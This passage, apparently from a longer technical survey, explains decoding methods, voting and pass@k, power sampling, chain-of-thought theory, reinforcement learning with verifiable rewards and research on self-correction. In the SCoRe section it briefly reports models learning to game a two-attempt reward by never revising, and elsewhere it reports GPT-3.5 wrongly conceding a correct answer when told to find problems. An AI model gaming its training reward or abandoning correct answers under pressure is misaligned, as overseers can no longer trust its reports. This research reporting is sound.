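| Token | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, $k=2$ | Nucleus, $p=0.8$ | Min-p, fraction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lock | 40% | 56% | 57% | 47% | 42% |
| drawer | 30% | 32% | 43% | 35% | 32% |
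| door | 15% | 8% | 0 | 18% | 16% |
| bowl | 10% | 4% | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| sky | 5% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling keeps three tokens here because the first two reach only 70%. Min-p sets its cutoff at a fifth of 40%, or 8%, so it keeps four. Both methods adapt to the model's confidence, while top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, which may be too many when the model is nearly certain and too few when dozens of words are reasonable.

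When min-p was introduced in 2024, its developers reported that it produced better and more varied text than older methods, especially at high temperatures. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer, who had led the "mirage" study of emergent abilities, and two colleagues re-examined the evidence and found that the original analysis of human ratings had left out data and used incorrect statistical tests, and that the ratings showed no advantage for min-p. Its advantage on benchmarks also disappeared when they tuned every method the same amount. Min-p is still a reasonable way to remove unlikely tokens, but there is little evidence that it improves on nucleus sampling.

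None of these methods helps when the model's favourite token is the mistake.

### Voting, checking and repeated sampling

Another method, self-consistency, samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems from this method. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer appears 45% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong, and more samples will make that more certain. Voting therefore corrects occasional slips but not a consistent misunderstanding or a missing fact.

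Best-of-n generates $n$ answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest, so the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one. The verifier might be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another trained model. It has to be very accurate, though. If 5% of answers are right, and a pass-or-fail verifier accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones, only about half of the accepted answers will be right.

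Repeated sampling measures whether any of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability $C$ of success,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-C)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent tries. Using that success requires a checker that can recognise it. This calculation applies to one problem at a time. If a model averages 5% on a benchmark because it always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest, it will still score 5% after 50 tries at each problem.

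With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A high pass@k shows that a model can produce the right final answer, but someone still has to check the reasoning.

### Power sampling

Low temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the probabilities of whole answers instead. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a complete answer $x$, they aim to sample it with probability

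$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This is the power distribution.

A small example shows how power sampling differs from low temperature. A model can begin an answer with A or B. A has two completions, each with a whole-answer probability of 0.3, and B has one, with 0.4. Ordinary sampling chooses B 40% of the time. With $\alpha=2$, power sampling squares the whole-answer probabilities, which gives A a weight of $0.09+0.09=0.18$ and B a weight of 0.16, so B's share rises to 47%. The equivalent low temperature squares the first-token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives A 0.36 and B 0.16, so B's share falls to 31%. Low temperature favours A because it has more continuations, whereas power sampling raises B's share because B leads to the single most probable answer. With $\alpha=4$, the value Karan and Du used, B's share would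 be 61% under power sampling and 16% under low temperature.

No program can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so Karan and Du used a method called Metropolis–Hastings, which needs only the ratio between two of them:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
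3. The program compares the two versions' probabilities raised to the power $\alpha$, and corrects for how easily the model would produce each as a rewrite. It always accepts the new version if this comparison favours it, and sometimes accepts it otherwise.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

With power sampling, the model generates about 8.8 times as many tokens on typical mathematics problems as it would for one ordinary answer. Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval) and 198 advanced science questions (GPQA). GRPO was applied to training problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from.

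| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
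| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. It also kept more variety than GRPO, with a higher pass@k on MATH500 for every $k$ above 1. But low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math gained on MATH500. The largest win over GRPO, on programming with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, came partly because GRPO made that model worse than it was before training. That model had also been instruction-tuned, so only the Qwen results are about base models.

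### Explaining the gains

Follow-up papers in 2026 greatly reduced the computation the method needs. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that the power distribution equals low-temperature sampling with a correction for how probable each token's continuations are. They estimate the correction from short trial continuations, which is over ten times faster than the original method. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting on the few tokens where the model is uncertain, and report speedups of up to 12.6 times. A model can also learn to imitate the sampler. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sampling with sixteen candidates added 12.4 points, and a model trained towards the power distribution gained 11.6 points while generating only one answer.

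Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, worked out when sharpening should help. If $R(\alpha)$ is the expected accuracy on a problem and $r(x)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r(x),\log p(x)\big).$$

Accuracy rises with $\alpha$ only when correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. On a network with random parameters, power sampling produced higher-probability text, but accuracy stayed at zero.

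The power distribution itself may not explain the gains. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical samplers don't reach this distribution and mostly search for probable text. On MATH500, a fast version of power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 70.6%. A simpler method, which repeatedly copied the four most probable of 16 partial answers, reached 70.0%. When the researchers trained the same base model to match the power distribution more faithfully, its answers became uselessly short. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the power distribution favours short answers. The same training did help an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which reached 78.4%.

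Power sampling can also interfere with voting. Suppose a right answer has three versions with a probability of 0.2 each, and a wrong answer has one version with a probability of 0.4. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 60% to 40%, but once power sampling squares the probabilities, it loses by 43% to 57%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that power sampling lowered the accuracy of combined answers in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points.

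Harder problems are a more serious difficulty. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Power sampling scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, about the same as greedy decoding (13.3%), but only 9.6% on the 2024 problems, well below greedy decoding (16.7%). A version trained by reinforcement learning scored about 23% on both. Power sampling also left 22.4% of AIME answers unfinished or without a final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling, so a longer limit might have helped.

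### What sampling reveals and what it can't add

Power sampling uses no correct answers or further training, so when it raises a base model's accuracy from 50% to 75%, the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Testing a model with a single ordinary sample can therefore badly underestimate what it learned from predicting text. But an earlier post-trained model wrote some of Qwen2.5-Math's training text, so Qwen2.5-Math's ability doesn't come purely from predicting what people wrote.

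A sampling method can make a model more reliable without letting it solve more problems. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500. It solved 400 at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Its average accuracy per attempt was higher with power sampling because it succeeded more consistently on problems it could already solve. If a right answer has a probability of one in a billion, a thousand ordinary attempts will almost certainly miss it, and sharpening the distribution, as power sampling does, will usually make it rarer.

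In another experiment on AIME, they let the base model write each answer, but wherever its top choice of token differed from that of the model trained with reinforcement learning, they used the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they kept the trained model's opening word but used the base model's top choice at later disagreements, accuracy was only 14.7%. The base model could often continue well from a better choice, but it didn't give that choice the highest probability.

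## Trials of written reasoning and reinforcement learning

Both models in that experiment wrote out their working, which changes how much a network can compute before it answers. One had also gone through reinforcement learning, a form of training that affects what working a model writes.

### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A transformer with 40 layers does 40 rounds of computation in sequence for each token. Each round can do many things in parallel, but if the model has to answer immediately, any chain of dependent steps must fit into those 40 rounds. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups hundreds of times. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, every written token goes back into the first layer and starts another 40 rounds. After 100 written tokens, the answer can depend on up to 4,000 rounds in sequence.

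In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this limit under a standard but unproved assumption in complexity theory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot solve problems like the cups for every number of swaps if it answers immediately, but it can if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the length of the input. Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a similar result that year for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

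An experiment on route-finding suggests that written steps also make a task easier to learn. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find the shortest route through small networks of points. With about 340,000 training examples, it learned to handle new large networks only if it first wrote partial routes and their lengths.

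Training on a method that followed one route to its end and then backtracked gave better results than training on the most efficient method, although the working was about 75% longer. This held even when the researchers fixed the total number of training tokens, and the model therefore saw about a third fewer networks. Simply repeating steps did not help. The model was more confident about each next token in the backtracking version, so Alberghi and colleagues suggest that each step followed more easily from the one before. Similarly, the star-graph models solved much deeper graphs once they learned to write the backward path.

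### Connecting facts that rarely appear together

Written steps can also help when no single step is hard. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An article on France names the capital, and an article on Paris describes its climate, but few texts connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has rarely seen.

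In their formal version, $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, so that

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose $B$ is true 90% of the time when $A$ is true and 10% of the time when it isn't, while $C$ is true 80% of the time when $B$ is true and 10% of the time when it isn't. If $A$ is true, the probability of $C$ is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$. A model trained on texts that mention $A$ with $B$, or $B$ with $C$, can learn both relationships without seeing $A$ and $C$ together. If it is told that $A$ is true and asked directly about $C$, it will tend to give $C$'s overall frequency, which is 45% if $A$ is true half the time. If it first writes down a value for $B$, sampled from its own probabilities, and then a value for $C$, it will write that $C$ is true in 73% of samples, because the intermediate step lets it combine the two relationships without new data.

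Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce bias in chains of this kind, under simplifying assumptions about how the model treats pairs it has never seen. They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables. When each training text covered a cluster of closely related variables, intermediate steps made the models much more accurate about pairs they had never seen together, even when the models chose the steps themselves. When each text covered nearly all the variables, steps gave no real advantage. Intermediate steps also helped little when the texts grouped variables that had little influence on one another, because the models had not learned reliable relationships to chain.

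This supports the strong claim about next-token prediction, since the networks had no other training and still produced useful intermediate steps. But the task was simple. The steps had the same format as the training texts, and the models only had to link particular variables, not apply a general rule to new ones.

### The first chain-of-thought results

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that large models did much better at mathematics when the prompt contained a few examples with written working, which they called a chain of thought. Eight such examples raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on the GSM8K school problems from 18% to 57%, with no change to its parameters. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained little or got worse, and small ones often wrote fluent working that made no sense.

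That threshold has since fallen considerably. Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 71% on the harder MATH500 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained without reinforcement learning. Training text now contains many more worked solutions, so the old threshold probably reflected training data as well as model size.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

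A prompt can encourage a model to write steps, but it doesn't teach the model which steps tend to succeed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this by trial and error. In GRPO, the version most of these studies use, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
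3. The program compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ to get the attempt's advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$.
4. Training shifts the parameters to make every token of the attempts with positive advantage more likely, and every token of the others less likely.

If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice, a small constant added to $\sigma$ avoids dividing by zero.)

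The checker tests only the answer, so every token in a successful attempt gets credit, including detours and mistakes. Comparing successes with failures partly corrects this. If a faulty shortcut appears in two of the four successful attempts and nine of the 12 failures, training only on the successes would teach the model the shortcut. GRPO would make the shortcut less likely, because it is more common among the failures.

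### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran the best-known test of this method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3 Base without first training it on worked solutions written by people. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but didn't suggest how to reason. The rewards depended only on the format and whether the answer was right.

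The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 competition problems during training, and reached 86.7% when the most common of several answers counted as its final answer. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its results, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches, none of which the developers had demonstrated. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training, and in one solution it stopped midway, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the reward did not penalize. To make the reasoning easier to read, the developers trained a second version with a few thousand conversational examples. This version scored only 59.0% on AIME at its first stage, but later training brought the final model, DeepSeek-R1, to 79.8%.

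Longer written reasoning is not always better. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in similar training, answers kept getting longer even on easy questions the model already got right. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made answers nearly twice as long but barely increased the reward. Answers grew longer partly because the training algorithm gave more weight to longer ones.

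Untaught behaviour is not always new, either. Qwen3-4B-Base already wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer before reinforcement learning, compared with 5.7 times afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy on AIME fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Making it open with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the gain from training. The trained model had evidently learned when to stop and check, and that is harder to copy than its use of the word "Wait".

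### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains come from new abilities or from using old ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they gave trained models and their base models many attempts at each problem. They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

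An invented example shows how training can raise accuracy while reducing the number of problems a model ever solves:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training has made the method that solves A so dominant that the model rarely tries the one that solves B.

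Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found one for five of six of the hardest AIME problems. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more likely answers, which is further evidence, but this comparison covered only two problems.

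*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an even clearer case. Reinforcement learning enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve 29 GSM8K problems that its base model got wrong with greedy decoding. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but they were not very hard for it, since 23.5% of its individual attempts at them were correct.

Zhang and colleagues found that the two models drew level on 120 AIME problems. The last row of the table is for their mixture of the two, in which the trained model supplies about 4% of the tokens:

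| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Mixture | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The mixture solved more problems than the trained model did alone, so the trained model's choices were more useful than its own score at 256 attempts suggests. The mixture's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could still be chance. The base model may also have benefited more from luck, because its final answers varied more, which gave it more chances to guess the right number.

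### Evidence that training can build new procedures

The opposing case began with ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, particularly puzzles of letters arranged in a grid. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports an experiment with a family of synthetic problems that required an unfamiliar strategy. After training in stages, the model solved the whole family.

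Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer on an artificial system of rules for rewriting strings, so that they could control what was in the training text. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining text showed only one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for the right final symbol.

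The harder problems took too many steps to fit within the limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It did so by writing compound steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused them on later problems. A copy trained only on its own successful attempts also found some valid compound steps, but it wrote many more invalid ones. One would expect this difference if comparison with failures matters.

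The result depended on the pretraining text. When it rarely contained several reductions in a row, reinforcement learning never reliably produced compound steps, even when the text contained more reductions overall.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long for this method, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. The researchers also checked nine circuits for a simplification that the training had neither demonstrated nor required, and the model used it correctly in seven.

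This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a new ability, but the problems were hard because of the token limit. The base model had already learned every individual rule and might have solved some of the problems with a higher limit. Training taught it to treat several steps as one, which is a modest kind of abstraction.

Other tests of combining skills give mixed results. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on problems made of two linked parts raised its accuracy on three-part problems to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on the number game Countdown could solve larger puzzles and use arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. Some arrangements remained difficult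 even though they involved no more levels of calculation than easier ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models that had mastered two skills separately often failed to combine them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

These failures fit the way the algorithm learns, since it gets no reward to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this by adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning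 lowered it by 0.5. The experiment shows a way past the obstacle, but because the teacher supplied part of the new ability, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can get past it alone. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

### Ring-Zero

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Tang and colleagues, from Ant Group and three Chinese universities, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. The resulting model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after the first stage of training. A 104-billion-parameter model reached only about 72% with the same method and more training steps. The smaller model also needed a specially designed reward to learn to lay out its working clearly and check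 it, but the larger one learned to do both without it.

To address the dispute, Tang and colleagues measured how many problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts as training went on. The number rose at first and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They call the early period discovery and the later one sharpening. On this account, both sides of the dispute could be right about different stages of training, since a comparison that starts after the early gains would find only sharpening.

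The early rise has more than one possible cause. The team reports that the base model rarely wrote step-by-step solutions and that training rewarded it for finishing its answers in the right format. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore have been ones it could already solve but rarely attempted properly. The team also describes the model's pretrained knowledge as a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve, and calls the patterns found in the discovery phase dormant. This view is closer to Yue and colleagues' position than the word "discovery" suggests.

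### What repeated attempts can settle

If a base model solves a problem several times in 256 attempts, with valid working, then reinforcement learning did not create its ability to solve that problem. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail 1,024 times in a row 36% of the time. No finite number of failures can prove that the chance is zero, and it almost never is, because a language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so it is more useful to test whether the model can produce one within a practical number of attempts.

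A model's success rate can rise greatly without the model learning any new step. If a solution has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The base model could already perform each step, so whether training selected an old ability or created a new one depends on whether "ability" means performing the steps or completing the whole solution.

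Researchers can't use scores on repeated attempts to distinguish this case from one in which the model has learned a new rule. Abdulsalam and colleagues could distinguish the two because they knew all the rules and could classify every step the model wrote. For ordinary language models, researchers would need to read the written reasoning and test whether the same method works on altered problems.

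If reinforcement learning mainly selects among procedures learned in pretraining, then next-token prediction produced most of the reasoning in models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the strong claim is largely right about what networks learn. If reinforcement learning also builds new procedures, prediction alone is not enough to produce them, and developers have to provide suitable problems and rewards. Even then, the rewriting experiment shows that what reinforcement learning can build depends on what the pretraining text contained. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mainly selects in short training runs on familiar mathematics, and builds some new procedures when training is long or moves gradually from easier to harder problems. The leading systems of 2026 have had far more reinforcement learning than the models Yue and colleagues tested, so the 2025 result is a poor guide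 to how much of these systems' ability came from pretraining.

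## Trials of self-correction

LeCun's argument that errors compound assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. In experiments on self-correction, a model answers a question and then gets a chance to revise its answer. Early papers reported large gains, but they used "self-correction" for three different situations. In some experiments, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and had the model revise only the wrong ones. In others, the model got outside feedback, such as the result of running its program. In the rest, called intrinsic self-correction, the model had to judge its answer alone. Only this last kind tests whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones without help.

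### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a single model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite it. The model can repeat the last two steps several times, and its parameters never change. For example, if the model is asked for a text that uses 20 to 30 given words, it might list the words it left out and then add them.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added an evaluator and a memory. The model attempts a task, the evaluator judges the attempt, and after a failure the model writes a short note on what went wrong. It then starts again with its last few notes in the prompt. In one simulated household task, the model had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first, went to the wrong desk and failed. It wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds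 of trials, the system completed 130 of 134 of these household tasks.

The evaluator varied from task to task. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it compared the model's answer with the correct one, and the model tried again only if its answer was wrong. GPT-4, which was also given the relevant passages, improved from 68% to 80% accuracy. For programming, the model wrote up to six of its own tests and ran its code on them. This raised GPT-4's score on the HumanEval tasks from 80% to 91%, but on another set, MBPP, the score fell from 80% to 77%. The tests were much less reliable on MBPP, where 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval.

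Shinn and colleagues also tried removing the tests. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 scored 60% with a single attempt, 68% with the full method, and 52% when it reflected on its code without running any tests. The last two scores each differ from the single-attempt score by only four problems, so this result alone is weak evidence that revising without tests does harm.

### Unaided revision

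Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) provided better evidence in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They let models revise their answers up to twice, with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised alone, one round | Revised alone, two rounds |
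|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The gains made when the correct answers were available are weak evidence of reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first choice, guessing among the other four would find the right answer within two tries half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as the model's own revisions did.

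The wording of the instruction to revise may have caused some of the losses. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a month's yogurt would cost $75, but when told to find problems with its answer, it replied that it had made a mistake. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy with more neutral instructions, such as to check whether the answer was correct, though GPT-4-Turbo's loss was sometimes only one question in 200.

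Some of Self-Refine's reported gains came from a weak first prompt. When the task was to write text using all the given words, revision had raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%, but the original instruction did not clearly require every word. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement, the first attempt used 82%, and revision lowered this to 75%. They also tested having copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine answers per problem, this method scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

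Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied similar standards to the wider literature. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Several positive results had used correct answers to guide correction or had started with poor prompts. Most of the well-supported successes involved reliable outside feedback, such as running code, or training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples. Unaided correction also worked where checking is much easier than answering, as with a list of politicians born in New York, which can be checked one name at a time. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was finding errors, because models could usually fix an error once they had reliable feedback about it.

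### Repairing and spoiling answers

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability $a$, and that revision repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Its accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)r.$$

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, its accuracy falls to 69%. The revisions fix six of the 30 wrong answers but spoil seven of the 70 right ones.

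To repair an answer, a model must detect the error and fix it. If this model fixes half of the errors it detects, a repair rate of 20% means it detects 40% of its errors. To gain from revision, it would have to detect more than 47% without spoiling more right answers than it does now, or keep detecting 40% and spoil fewer than 8.6% of its right answers.

In general, revision helps only when

$$a < \frac{r}{r+s}.$$

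The limit here is 67%, so the same model would gain from revision if it started at 60%. If the rates stayed constant, repeated revision would move its accuracy toward 67%. This could explain why GPT-3.5 recovered slightly in its second round on CommonSenseQA, since by then it had more wrong answers to correct.

The more accurate a model already is, the stricter the requirement for self-correction to help. At 95% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the spoiling rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point. The errors that remain in accurate models may also be harder to repair. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of those of a DeepSeek model, which more often set up the problem wrongly.

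### SCoRe

The obvious way to train self-correction is to show a model examples of it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. When they trained it only on cases where it had corrected a wrong answer, revision lowered accuracy by even more, because the examples never showed it leaving a right answer alone. When they trained it on wrong answers paired with right ones, revision raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When they added examples of right answers that stayed right to these pairs, the model's revisions never changed whether an answer was right.

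The researchers identified two reasons for these failures. First, training changes the mistakes a model makes, so examples based on its old mistakes become a poor guide to correcting its new ones. In a programming test, a model trained on paired answers got much better at repairing another model's programs, but revision still made its own programs worse. Second, a model can score well in training by giving its best answer first and then leaving it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to the same behaviour.

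Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't raise its reward simply by answering better the first time. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

$$b = \alpha(r_2-r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With the bonus, the second answer earns $1+\alpha$ for repairing an error, 1 for keeping a right answer and $-\alpha$ for spoiling one. The training program checks answers against the correct ones, but the finished model has to revise without them.

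After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% after revision. Before training, revision had lowered its score by 11.2 points, so Kumar and colleagues describe the change as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Revision did this on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, with a different Gemini model, revision added 12.2 points after training, compared with 3.0 before.

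SCoRe also did well in a comparison with voting, which many earlier studies had left out. With 32 answers per problem, voting over separate attempts added 7.4 points, while using half of the answers to revise the other half before voting added 10.5.

### The blind spot for a model's own errors

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate these cases, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2. When the same statement appeared as the model's own, it stopped there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

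$$1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's text})}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. At that average, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's text would correct only 28% of the same errors in its own.

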